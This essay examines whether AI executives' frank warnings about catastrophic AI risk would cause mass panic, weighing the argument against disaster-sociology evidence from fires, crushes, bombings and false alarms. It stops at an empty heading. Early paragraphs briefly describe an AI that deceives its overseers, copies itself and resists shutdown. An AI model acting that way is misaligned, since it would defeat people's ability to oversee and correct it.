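# Mass Panic, Elite Panic and Public Warnings about AI Catastrophe

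## The argument that AI warnings would cause panic, and what panic means

Mass panic is fear that spreads through many people and causes reckless or selfish acts that harm them or others. Officials who must warn the public about a flood, an epidemic or a chemical leak often worry about causing it, and some have withheld warnings for that reason. The same worry now arises about warnings of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who build the most advanced AI systems believe the technology could kill a very large number of people, and whether they should say so plainly depends partly on how the public would respond.

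Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills very many people or ends human control of the future. A small group might misuse AI to design a biological weapon or to attack power and water systems. People might also lose control of an AI system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes both risks, along with a scenario in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow, until the resulting systems are too capable for their makers to control.

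Researchers call their personal estimate of the chance of such an outcome "p(doom)", and their figures vary widely. According to Axios, the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the problem for many years, are much more pessimistic. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding. All of these estimates are judgements, since nobody has a way to measure the probability.

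Disaster sociology studies how people and organisations behave when a flood, fire, explosion or similar event strikes. Much of the evidence comes from fieldwork. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993), by the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, reports that the Disaster Research Center, the university institute in Delaware where he worked, had carried out more than 535 field studies between 1963 and the early 1990s. The field's best-known finding is that mass panic is rare, which makes its work relevant to what AI companies tell the public.

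### The four premises

People who worry that warnings about AI will cause panic usually put the point in a sentence or less. Spelled out, the argument from panic has four premises:

1. Frank statements by AI executives about catastrophic risk would greatly frighten many people.
2. Greatly frightened people commonly panic.
3. The harm would exceed the good that the warning does.
4. Silence would prevent the harm, and no way of warning would do so at less cost.

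The conclusion is that AI executives should not state their beliefs about catastrophic risk frankly. The argument depends on all four premises, so anyone who rejects one of them can reject the conclusion.

Here, a frank statement is one in which the speaker names the outcome they fear and how likely they think it is, in roughly the terms they would use with a colleague. It can be hard to tell how likely a speaker thinks an outcome is. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that, if advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. They also quote him at a question session in April 2024, putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent. The second figure has no time limit, so the two need not conflict, but an audience that heard only one of them would get a very different impression. Frankness comes in degrees, and people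 can use the argument from panic to justify softened wording as well as complete silence.

Disaster research bears most directly on the premise that greatly frightened people commonly panic, which is a claim about behaviour. A survey in which most respondents say that AI scares them supports the claim about fear (premise 1), but it is not evidence for or against the claim about panic.

The comparison of harm and good (premise 3) can be written as *pH* > *B*, where *p* is the chance that a frank statement sets off a panic, *H* is the harm the panic would do, and *B* is the good the warning does, for example by leading governments to act sooner. The rarity of panic therefore cannot settle the matter alone, because a small *p* could still count if *H* were enormous or *B* close to nothing. But the executives in question believe in the danger, and on their own beliefs *B* could be very large.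 If a warning lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation in a world of eight billion people. A panic would have to be far worse than any stampede to outweigh that. This calculation assumes that the warning has such an effect, and a warning that nobody can act on might have none.

Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that silence would work, which is false if the news comes out anyway, for instance because an employee resigns and publishes it. The second is that there is no better way to warn people. A company might get most of the benefit of a warning with less of the fear by saying what the danger is, what it is doing about it and what governments could do. If such a warning is possible, the case for silence fails even if the other premises are true.

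The argument from panic also differs from the complaint that the warnings are false or overblown. Somebody who thinks that AI poses no serious danger can object to the executives' statements on that ground alone, without claiming that the public would panic. The argument is relevant only among people who accept that the danger may be real. That makes premise 3 harder to defend, because the harm from badly chosen purchases, heated talk and clumsy protests then has to outweigh the harm of leaving people ignorant of a threat to their lives.

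### Who makes the argument

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In a series of posts on X that soon reached millions of people, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though Coxon hears the same people "express fear privately".

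That is a charge both that the fear exists and that the people who feel it tone it down in public. Colleagues quickly supported the first part. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they tend to be. If Marks is right, the senior staff who give most of the interviews are also the most worried, which makes the second part more plausible but does not confirm it. Neither reply compares what a particular executive told a journalist with what that executive said in the office, and Coxon's post named nobody.

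Coxon explained the executives' motive as a wish to sound sensible. That is a worry about their own credibility, and they would have it even if the public were calm.

AI leaders have shown other signs of reticence, but none of the sources reporting them gives fear of public panic as the reason. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a *Politico* interview in which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark promised that in 2025 he and the company would be "more forthright" about their views, especially on the speed of progress. Presumably they had been less forthright before. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* observes that some leaders avoid the language of superintelligence and existential risk and focus on the benefits. In September 2026 Amodei went further in a CBS News interview headlined *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*.

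Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes closest to saying on the record that he is holding back. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies on safety, traces the change in his language and quotes him in 2015 as saying that AI would most likely "sort of lead to the end of the world". Speaking to Axios (2026) on September 2, 2026, before a summit of technology ministers, he said "I don't want to go too doomer here" and added that things had gone well so far. In the same interview, he said that the next models would be sobering for everybody and that the industry was sailing in unknown waters. On stage, he explained his restraint by saying that OpenAI wanted to describe the future accurately and avoid both blind optimism and "doomerism".

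It is hard to find an AI executive who has publicly cited panic as a reason to say less. Mostly, other people attribute this motive to them. The lack of a quotation is weak evidence that executives don't hold the view, because anyone who did would have good reason not to announce it. Saying "We are not telling you everything, in case you panic" would itself alarm people. The worry comes up more readily in private conversations about AI risk, where a listener may accept the danger but still object to frightening other people with it.

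Softened language does not establish that executives fear causing panic, because it has too many other possible causes. An executive may want to keep the respect of journalists or avoid upsetting investors. Competition matters too. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes commercial and geopolitical pressures that work against the executives' safety concerns. There is also honest doubt about the numbers. Axios points out that 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while an airline passenger told of a 10 percent chance of a crash would leave the plane. An executive who declines to give a newspaper a percentage may expect readers to misunderstand it. Being frank with ministers and regulators in private but vague in public would point more specifically to a fear of panic, since executives who feared looking foolish would be careful with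 both audiences.

The executives have also warned the public. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the signatories included top executives from three of the leading companies. Amodei published a long essay of warnings in January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised for general readers. In a speech in Berkeley, printed in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), Clark called himself "deeply afraid" and argued that the best hope was to tell far more people what the labs are worried about and then ask them how they feel. Clark's reasoning contradicts premise 3. Clark considers public concern useful because it gives politicians cover for more ambitious policies than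 a conversation among insiders would allow.

Some critics accuse the same companies of the opposite. A commentary in The Independent argues that AI firms cause panic about the scale of AI as a marketing tactic. Axios reports a related suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour the leading companies. Coxon anticipated this accusation and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. Both accusations could be true of different people, or of one person speaking to different audiences, but they cannot both explain the same statement.

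The argument from panic is worth testing even if no executive ever makes it in public. It may influence decisions without being stated, officials in other fields have openly acted on it, and its soundness does not depend on who holds it.

### Groundless fear and panic flight

Axios opened its report on the Coxon affair by saying that an "online panic" had erupted, meaning that millions of people had read something alarming and were arguing about it. Journalists often use the word this way, which is fine in a headline, but disaster researchers would not describe reading posts on a phone as panic.

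Those researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as panic. Quarantelli (2001) sorts most definitions into two groups in *The Sociology of Panic*, a review written for an encyclopedia. The older idea, which comes from everyday speech, equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The word goes back to the Greek god Pan, who supposedly could fill people with sudden terror when no threat was present. On this view, panic is the emotion itself, whatever the frightened person then does.

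The other idea is that panic is a kind of behaviour. Panic flight is headlong escape in which people drop even the strongest social rules, so that parents might abandon small children to save themselves. Disaster researchers add that people flee in this way only when they think they can still get out. Sailors in a sunken submarine and miners behind a rockfall, who see no way to escape, do not panic in this sense.

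The choice between these definitions affects what a defender of silence can claim. If an executive with good reason to believe that AI may kill everyone says so and terrifies the audience, the audience's fear is based on the same good reason. Under the older definition, that fear cannot be panic, however intense it is. Someone who accepts the danger but defends silence therefore has to rely on a claim about how people would behave.

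In 1963 the sociologist Neil Smelser tried to combine the two ideas, panic as fear and panic as an act, by defining panic as "collective flight based on a hysterical belief". Quarantelli notes that this definition covers both a crowd rushing for a door and investors rushing to sell. But it assumes that terror and flight go together, which other researchers reject. Terrified people can also stand still or help a neighbour down the stairs. To apply the definition, an observer must also judge whether a belief is hysterical, and in the case of AI that is most of what the two sides disagree about.

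Definitions that call panic irrational have a similar problem. Someone who runs down a smoke-filled corridor towards a door they don't know is locked looks irrational to an investigator who has the floor plan. Researchers who reconstructed fires and disasters from the point of view of the people inside them found that the behaviour usually made sense given what those people knew, and several concluded that the word "irrational" explained nothing. Some also proposed that sociology give up "panic" as a technical term, and Quarantelli thought this might well happen.

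Quarantelli had set out the conditions for panic flight in the earlier paper of 1993. People have to perceive all of the following:

- an extremely sudden and direct threat to their own lives, within a very limited space;
- a chance of escaping it by their own actions;
- no prospect of help from the others around them.

A fire in a nightclub or hotel can meet these conditions. Most disasters do not, because they spread over a whole town, give people some time, and leave them among relatives and neighbours. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for panic, so most people may still behave well even where they hold. Quarantelli also distinguished fear from panic. Any sane person in great danger will be afraid, but it is a mistake to assume that frightened people will then flee wildly, run about aimlessly or break down.

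An interview about a danger that may be some years away meets these conditions poorly. Listeners are not in a place they could escape by running for an exit. If the interview convinces them that nothing can save them, they lose the hope of escape that panic flight depends on, though the interview may harm them in other ways.

A university prank shows how much definitions of panic can differ. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a software engineer recalls that in his first year, he and some friends went into a packed computer room where students were writing term papers and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students switched computers off, pulled cables out of machines that were already off, screamed and ran from the room. He compares the prank to shouting fire in a crowded theatre. The reaction is a clear case of panic if panic means groundless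 fear, since there was no virus, but it fits Quarantelli's conditions poorly, since the threat was to essays and nobody's life was in danger. The account is also one man's memory of a night long ago. The pranksters knew that their alarm was false, whereas the executives in the argument from panic believe theirs.

### Five uses of one word

In *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (2025), the sociologist Benigno Aguirre distinguishes five ways researchers use "panic".

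| Use | What it refers to | Examples in Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Panic attack | A short period of intense fear in one person, with symptoms such as a racing heart and a feeling of choking | About 1.7 percent of the US population in a given year |
| Mass hysteria | Physical symptoms that spread through a group without a clear medical cause | The laughter epidemic of 1962 in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania |
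| Panic flight | Flight by a body of people from a real or imagined threat | Escapes from burning buildings; routs of armies |
| Moral panic and "deviance epidemics" | Public demands for protection from a category of people whom others see as dangerous | Campaigns against people seeking refuge across the southern US border |
| Widespread anxiety | Unease and distrust across a whole society that has lost its usual ways of handling risk | The scare over mad cow disease in Europe |

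Aguirre guesses that the two medical uses account for 75 to 80 percent of the research literature on panic, and moral panic for another 15 to 20 percent. Flight from enclosed spaces, the kind most people picture, makes up perhaps 5 percent or less. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that most published research on "panic" has no bearing on how crowds respond to danger.

Aguirre's categories overlap, and not every example fits its category. Mad cow disease appears both as panic flight in open spaces and as widespread anxiety. Crowds that gather outside a bank to withdraw their savings are classed as mass hysteria leading to panic flight, although they may have no physical symptoms and are moving towards the bank. Aguirre concedes that researchers have not agreed on how valid most of these constructions are or how to measure them, but would still rather compare the types than give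 up the word "panic".

A moral panic is an exaggerated public reaction against a group or practice that people see as a threat to society, and it involves no flight. A defender of the AI industry could apply the term to a wave of hostility towards AI companies. But calling the reaction exaggerated assumes that the companies are less dangerous than the public thinks, which is the main question in dispute. Of the five uses of "panic", widespread anxiety is probably closest to what a frank warning about AI would produce. Anxiety is unpleasant and may weaken trust in institutions, but it is a state of mind, and people can be anxious for years while they go to work and look after their children.

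The argument from panic requires "panic" to mean the same thing in every premise. If it means strong fear, then greatly frightened people panic by definition, but it doesn't follow that they cause harm on the scale premise 3 requires. If it means a stampede, the harm is obvious, but the step from fear to panic needs evidence. Much of the argument's appeal may come from switching between these meanings. Defining panic as flight is too narrow, because people who worry about AI warnings also have bank runs and panic buying in mind. A fairer definition of mass panic is spreading fear that causes people to act recklessly or selfishly and harm themselves or others. This covers more than flight and excludes fear that does no harm.

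### Three hard cases

When the towers of the World Trade Center collapsed in September 2001, people in the surrounding streets ran. The threat was sudden and deadly, it covered a few city blocks, and running offered a real chance of survival, so two of Quarantelli's conditions were present. But the fear was well founded, and running was the right thing to do. Whether any of it was panic depends on details such as how people treated each other, which a film of the crowd may not show. A man who pulls a stranger into a doorway as he runs is still following the ordinary rules of social life, while one who knocks her down to get past is not. Witnesses to such scenes readily say that everyone panicked, but running alone doesn't show whether people did, and a researcher who counts every report of running as a report of panic will find far too much of it.

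In early 2020, as the coronavirus spread, shoppers in many countries emptied the shelves of toilet paper. This is better described as a run than as panic buying, the term newspapers used. A run is a rush to buy goods or withdraw money that can cause the shortage each person fears. Nobody was fleeing, and nobody's life depended on toilet paper. The typical shopper who saw a half-empty shelf and took two packs instead of one was making a reasonable guess about what the shelf would look like the next day. Only a shopper who filled a garage, knowing that others would go without, clearly fits the definition of mass panic.

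This case exposes a weakness in replies to the argument from panic that only dispute the word "panic". A family that cannot find toilet paper has the same problem whether or not sociologists call the cause panic. Somebody who favours silence could drop the word and argue that frank warnings would cause runs. That argument would be more careful, but it would have to show that the runs were likely and serious enough to outweigh the good of the warning, and a few weeks of bare shelves would do little to show that.

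Selling shares on bad news falls within Smelser's definition, provided the belief behind the sale is hysterical. Suppose the head of an AI company says on television that its next model carries a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe, and shareholders sell the same afternoon. Some will have worked out that governments may now restrict the company and that its expected profits are lower. They are responding to information, and it would be odd to call that panic merely because the price fell. Others may sell at any price because everyone else is selling. Their position resembles that of a crowd at a narrow exit, since those who leave first lose least, though they risk money rather than their lives.

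Silence in this case would also protect different people. A company that hides its fears to avoid a sell-off protects its current shareholders, often including its own executives, from losses, while new buyers pay a price that does not reflect what the executives believe. The example is plausible. Axios noted that when Hubinger published his estimate in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

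## How often mass panic occurs in disasters

Premise 2 of the argument from panic is that very frightened people commonly panic. This should be easiest to confirm in fires, bombings and crowd crushes, where the danger is close and deadly and people have only minutes or seconds to act. Researchers have looked for panic in such events since the Second World War, using surveys, field visits, police interviews and video. They have found little, although they have never measured how often it happens, and a few of the exceptions are serious.

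### Bombed cities and seven hundred field studies

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which the government set up in 1944 to study the effects of air attack, produced some of the earliest evidence on mass panic. Its staff interviewed civilians in Germany and Japan after the fighting ended. The sociologist Lee Clarke reports in *Panic* (2002), an article for general readers, that the staff found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo. According to Aguirre, hysteria and panic flight were rare in Germany even in the last two years of the war, and most civilians kept working and taking part in community life.

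The record for Hiroshima and Nagasaki is more mixed. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, notes that some reports, including one by the Survey, describe confusion, hysteria and mass flight, but he judges these reactions untypical. Most of the survivors whose accounts he cites were terrified and in shock, and wanted to get home or find people they knew. One woman struggled to her feet and joined a group walking out of the city.

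These findings have limits. German factory workers who turned up for work after a raid may have had little choice, since the state punished absence. A survey covering months of bombing could also miss a few minutes of panic at the door of a shelter.

By 2002 the Disaster Research Center had carried out nearly 700 field studies of floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and other disasters. Its co-founder, Quarantelli, wrote to Clarke that he would struggle to cite more than "a very few marginal instances of anything that could be called panic behavior".

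Quarantelli knew the material better than anyone, but his remark is a recollection, not a count. It also covers many events, such as slow floods, that do not meet his conditions for panic flight, so the absence of panic in them is weak evidence of how people behave in a crowded room on fire.

### The Beverly Hills Supper Club fire

Between 2,400 and 2,800 people were at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a large restaurant and nightclub in Southgate, Kentucky, when it caught fire on the evening of May 28, 1977. At least 1,200 of them were in the Cabaret Room, which the fire marshal had approved for 617. The building had no sprinklers, fire alarm or smoke detectors. *NFPA Case Study* (Duval, 2006) describes the fire for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes many of the safety codes used in the United States. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024), a doctoral dissertation,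 reconstructs the evening from 344 statements to the Kentucky State Police and other records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:40 pm | An employee finishes tidying the Zebra Room, a small function room, and leaves it empty |
| 8:45–8:50 | Staff discover a fire there and try to put it out with extinguishers |
| 9:01 | The front desk calls the fire department |
| 9:04 | The first firefighters arrive at the front of the building |
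| 9:06 | An employee, Walter Bailey, goes on stage and tells the Cabaret Room to leave |
| 9:15 | Firefighters reach the rear of the Cabaret Room |
| 9:20 | Fire has engulfed the room, and nobody else gets out unaided |

The fire department therefore arrived before the people in the building's most crowded room knew about the fire. The time of Bailey's announcement is the NFPA investigators' best estimate, and witnesses placed it anywhere between 8:45 and 9:10.

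The Cabaret Room had three exits, two at the sides that led outdoors and one at the front that led back into the club. As Clarke tells it, a few people tried the front exit, met smoke and fire, and turned back, while the others lined up calmly at the side exits. When smoke poured in, some people screamed or pushed, and some climbed over tables and chairs. According to NFPA Journal's *Dinner Disaster* (2021), smoke and flames cut off two of the three exits, so almost everyone still inside headed for one pair of doors to the left of the stage.

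Searchers found 125 of the dead near those doors and another 34 near the exit to the right of the stage. These positions are approximate, because rescuers had already carried out many of the dead and injured when investigators made the count. Duval gives a total of 164 deaths, including two people in another function room and three who died in hospital. Other accounts give 165.

The medical examiner attributed every death to smoke and carbon monoxide, although the bodies heaped at a door might suggest a stampede. This finding is less certain than it seems because the examiner performed only a limited number of autopsies and the NFPA saw just five reports. How people behaved on the way to the doors is better evidence.

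In *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, Johnson (1987), a sociologist at the University of Cincinnati, used the interviews and observations in the police records to test two theories. One was the classical idea that terror makes people irrational. The other was that people remain rational but decide that the rules of civility no longer apply, and then compete for the exits. He found support for neither. Some people did compete, but within limits and to get their group out. Aguirre adds that people pushed and yelled when locked doors sent them back against the flow. Even then, most people stayed orderly, and help was more common than aggression. In a questionnaire that Young cites, 86 percent of respondents said an employee had helped them find their exit.

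The timings suggest that the late warning did far more harm than any pushing. Johnson and a colleague studied 1,215 people who had been in the Cabaret Room. About 1,050 of them got out in the 14 minutes after Bailey spoke, or roughly 75 a minute. At that rate, the 160 or so who died near the exits needed about two more minutes, and the staff had known about the fire for at least 16 minutes before the announcement. This crude calculation probably understates the value of an earlier warning, because people who left sooner would have had clear air and three usable exits.

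Duval's list of factors that contributed to the deaths includes overcrowding, too few exits, the lack of an evacuation plan and staff attempts to put out the fire before telling the guests. The list does not include panic, and nothing in it suggests that the staff kept quiet for fear of causing one. However, *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, a review of this fire and several other disasters, links the general pattern of late warnings to misconceptions about panic.

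US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky* reproduces a newspaper chronology, which records that a grand jury in 1978 nonetheless blamed the victims' "panic". The same jury said that people in the Cabaret Room had stayed in their seats too long after hearing the order to leave, which would mean that they were not alarmed enough early on.

### The crush at the Who concert

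On December 3, 1979, eleven young people died outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati while waiting to see the rock group The Who. Press reports collected in Working with Crowds' *1979 The Who concert tragedy* called the incident a "human stampede" and a "mad scramble". Most of the tickets, 14,770 of about 18,350, were for general admission, so people who got in early could stand closest to the stage.

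*Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (Johnson, 1987) analysed transcripts of interviews with people in the crowd and police officers on duty. It found no stampede over the fallen. People tried to help one another, and most of those who did compete were struggling to get out of the crush, not into the concert. According to Clarke, about 8,000 people were waiting in a space too small for them, and some 25 fell after the doors opened. Those nearby formed a human cordon to protect them, but the pressure from behind was too great. People further back kept moving forward because they didn't know anyone was on the ground.

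A crowd can kill people without panicking. Most of this crowd was not frightened, so the concert is a weaker test of premise 2 than the Supper Club fire. It is more useful as a warning that newspaper reports can be misleading. In Ghana in 2001, 130 people died in what the press called a soccer stampede. The police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000, and the exits were locked.

### The World Trade Center and the London bombings

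Almost everyone below the floors where the aircraft struck the World Trade Center in September 2001 survived, which could not have happened if the people on the stairs had fought each other. Mawson summarises a study in which the fire researcher Guylène Proulx analysed 324 first-person accounts by survivors. In the first few minutes, 83 percent judged the situation very serious, but only 55 percent left at once. Another 13 percent stopped to collect belongings, and 20 percent secured files or searched their floors before leaving.

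In newspaper accounts, survivors describe people moving down the stairs in single file, without cutting in, and passing supplies and information along the line. Outside, boats carried hundreds of thousands of people across New York Harbor. Aguirre cites a study of this improvised operation that found no competitive flight, although tens of thousands of people wanted places on the boats.

The towers are a slightly weaker test than they appear. Below the impact, the stairs were mostly usable, and probably few people expected the buildings to fall. The people above the impact faced the conditions in which panic is possible according to theory, but nearly all of them died, so there are hardly any accounts of how they behaved.

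The bombings of London underground trains and a bus on July 7, 2005 left passengers close to the dead and injured. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher gathered information from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Their respondents described feeling united with the strangers around them, and people took risks to help each other. They also felt they were still in danger after the explosions. Aguirre treats this as evidence against the idea that crowds become irrational. It is also directly relevant to premise 2, because these people were afraid while they helped.

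### Why people stay orderly

Researchers disagree about why people behave this well. One view is that everyday rules continue to apply, so people who queue, hold doors and look after their friends on an ordinary evening do the same in a fire. The Supper Club fire fits this view well. Several waiters told the police that they had gone back for the guests at "their" tables, which Young treats as an extension of their job.

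Mawson puts more weight on attachment. In his view, people in danger do not mainly want to get away from the threat. They want to reach people and places they know. Whether they flee depends on how severe the danger seems and on whether the people they are attached to are with them:

| | With familiar people | Alone or among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild danger** | People draw together and usually stay | Visitors leave in an orderly way, often for home |
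| **Severe danger** | Families and neighbours leave together, with occasional flight | Intense flight, which observers often call mass panic |

The psychologist Jonathan Sime tested the idea of mass panic against accounts from 500 survivors of the 1973 fire at Summerland, a British resort complex. About 3,000 people were present, and 50 died. Among people who were apart from their group when the fire caught them, about half still escaped with the whole group, and 73 percent left with at least one member. Restaurant staff left by the fire stairs they used for work, while most guests headed for the familiar main entrance. A crowd that was merely fleeing would have spread more evenly over the exits.

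Attachment to companions can be deadly. In one bar at Summerland, all 13 people who died had been with their groups when they learned of the fire. Aguirre describes the same pattern at the Station, a nightclub in Rhode Island where a fire killed 100 of 465 people in 2003. Many couples and friends who were in different parts of the club when the fire started moved towards each other through thick smoke. Death rates rose with group size, with a correlation of 0.86, and were lowest among patrons who had come alone. The correlation at the Supper Club was 0.79. Researchers have not agreed on the explanation, but large groups probably lost time looking for missing members.

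Drury and his colleagues offer a third account, based on shared identity. When a threat hits everyone alike, strangers begin to think of themselves as a group rather than as separate individuals, and so they help each other. *Everyone for themselves* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) found broad support for this account in interviews with 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, though the sample averaged fewer than two survivors per emergency.

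The London evidence favours shared identity over attachment, at least for crowds of strangers. Mawson's table predicts intense flight when people face severe danger without anyone they know, as many passengers on those trains must have done. Unlike shared identity, though, attachment explains why people walked back into burning buildings to look for a husband or a sister. The accounts can all be partly right, but they differ in what they imply about when order might fail. Shared identity makes the clearest prediction, that help should be scarcer in a crowd with no common experience of the threat.

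### How good the evidence is

No one has measured how often panic occurs. Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters, there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare. Such a survey would need a representative sample of events, a single definition of panic, and an estimate of how many people panicked in each event. The existing evidence consists of case studies and the judgement of experienced researchers. The cases were not all chosen in ways that favour one side. Johnson picked two events that looked like panics, so his failure to find panic in them is stronger evidence that it is rare than its absence from an ordinary flood.

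There are also fewer independent observations than publications. Johnson's work and Young's dissertation draw on the same police interviews about the Supper Club. In a 2025 review, the most recent in the field, Aguirre finds that irrational behaviour among evacuees is rare, and complains that a minority of engineers and computer scientists still assume it in their models. But the review relies heavily on cases already described: the Supper Club, the Station, Summerland, New York and London.

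Most of the testimony comes from survivors, who may remember wrongly or leave things out. Someone who shoved a stranger aside has a strong reason not to tell the police. The Station survivors said that they had not panicked but that people around them had, and both claims are suspect. Researchers also cannot interview the people who died, who include those with the most reason to panic.

Physical evidence and video help with this problem. Rhode Island's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies from the Station showed no sign of blows or other violence. A television cameraman was filming in the club for a report on nightclub safety, and Duval used his footage to time the fire. The crowd began to react 19 seconds after the band's fireworks went off. By 1 minute 53 seconds, people had piled up at the front door, where those who had escaped were trying to pull them free. After the 2017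 Mexico City earthquake, Aguirre and a colleague did a preliminary study of hundreds of YouTube videos. They saw people run from buildings that might collapse, but they saw no violence and only three or four people overcome by screaming and crying.

One researcher who was present at the event he studied reported much more panic. D. D. Smith was in a room at the Tower of London when a terrorist bomb exploded there on July 17, 1974. According to Aguirre, Smith judged that 20 of the roughly 80 people in the room immediately afterwards acted in panic and another 20 in a confused way. Smith still concluded that social norms had guided people's behaviour, and groups told their members when to stop rushing for the exit. This is only one case, and Smith may have used the word "panic" more loosely than Johnson did. But a quarter of the room is a large share, which raises the possibility that interviews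 after the event miss some of what happened.

The definition of panic matters at least as much as the method. Clarke points out that the Supper Club guests did not hit each other with chairs or pull each other's hair, but this sets a high bar, because people can act selfishly and cause harm without doing anything so dramatic. Some of the pushing at the exits may have counted as mass panic in the broader sense. Young lists "Group behavior does not include panic" among the lessons of earlier research before analysing the Supper Club data, and a researcher who starts from that rule is unlikely to record a panic.

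Mawson's theory has a similar weakness. During the Second World War, the army historian S. L. A. Marshall described seven incidents in which a line of infantry broke because soldiers saw a few comrades run to the rear and did not know why. The first to run had a legitimate or at least reasonable excuse. Mawson suggests that the others ran to stay close to their comrades rather than to escape danger. He may be right, but if running away with other people counts as affiliation, it is hard to imagine a mass flight that would count against the theory.

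Critics of the word "panic" can fairly reply that they define it strictly because observers tend to apply the label afterwards, especially when many people have died. When an airliner crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999, one survivor told investigators that "panic set in". He then described how he and several other men had pulled open a hole in the fuselage, and how he had let a flight attendant and six to eight others out before him. A count based on witnesses' use of the word would include his account as a case of panic.

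People can also respond badly to a disaster without panicking. Mawson cites a 1951 study in which only 12 to 25 percent of adults fled on learning that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent. Three-quarters or more made aimless and irrelevant movements, but this was not panic in the sense premise 2 requires.

### Flight from fires and false alarms

Some events fit the popular picture better, including the Tokyo firestorm and probably the fire at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub, which killed 492 people in November 1942. Duval reports that the revolving door at the main entrance quickly jammed as people pushed towards it, and that firefighters later found about 200 bodies there. Another 100 lay at an exit where the crush had forced an inward-opening door shut. However, most of the club's other doors were locked or hidden, and a person at the back of the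 crowd could not have known that the pressure was holding a door closed. Many victims died at their tables before they had time to run.

Mawson accepts that the older theory of panic, in which people flee when they see danger and closing exits, explains the classic theatre fires. The dispute is about how far to generalise from those fires. Premise 2 requires panic to be common, and an occasional disaster in a badly built room is not enough to show that.

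False alarms are a more awkward counterexample, because people run and get hurt when there is no threat. In Turin in June 2017, a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. In *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019* (2022), Barr, Drury and Choudhury searched ten years of British news reports for similar incidents. They found 126 false alarms, but could confirm that people had run in only 26. There were few serious injuries, and the reports described competitive behaviour relatively rarely. News coverage is uneven, however, and may have missed minor incidents.

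The largest British case took place around Oxford Street in London on November 24, 2017. *Explaining a collective false alarm* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs it from 39 interviews, 34 videos and dozens of news reports and social media posts. An altercation between two men on a crowded underground platform led some people to think they had heard gunfire. The police received about 600 reports of shots. Crowds ran from the station, and people in the streets who saw them coming ran too, or hid in shops. People pushed at doorways and on escalators, and some were trampled. Sixteen people needed medical attention.

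Newspapers called this mass panic, but the researchers argue that it resembled how people behave in real emergencies. There had been five high-profile terrorist incidents in Britain that year, and two-thirds of the interviewees mentioned recent attacks without prompting. Many had hesitated at first and looked for more information. The sight of armed police then seemed to confirm the danger. One woman said she would have been "crazy to ignore" a crowd screaming and running towards her.

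This is a good answer to the charge that the crowd was irrational, but it does not settle the matter. The interviews took place in 2022, more than four years later, when people had had plenty of time to make sense of what they did. The team also screened out volunteers who showed signs of anxiety or depression. This was ethically right but may have excluded some of those who reacted most strongly, although only three people failed the screening. And someone with good reason to run can still knock another person down. In a summary of their earlier review, Barr and colleagues write that fewer than half of the incidents involved reports of competitive behaviour such as pushing and trampling, but that could still be many incidents.

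The researchers found that cooperation on Oxford Street was only sporadic, and weaker than in some genuine attacks. A lack of shared identity may explain this. People did not know what or where the threat was, some ran towards the station while others ran away from it, and any stranger might have been the attacker. People who ended up together, for instance in the basement of a shop, talked, shared phones and food, and comforted each other.

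Barr and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty had done more harm than the fact that the alarm was false. Although awareness of recent attacks had made people quicker to run, the researchers recommended continuing to warn the public about terrorism and being specific about the threat, partly because hiding it can damage trust.

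## How people react to alarming announcements

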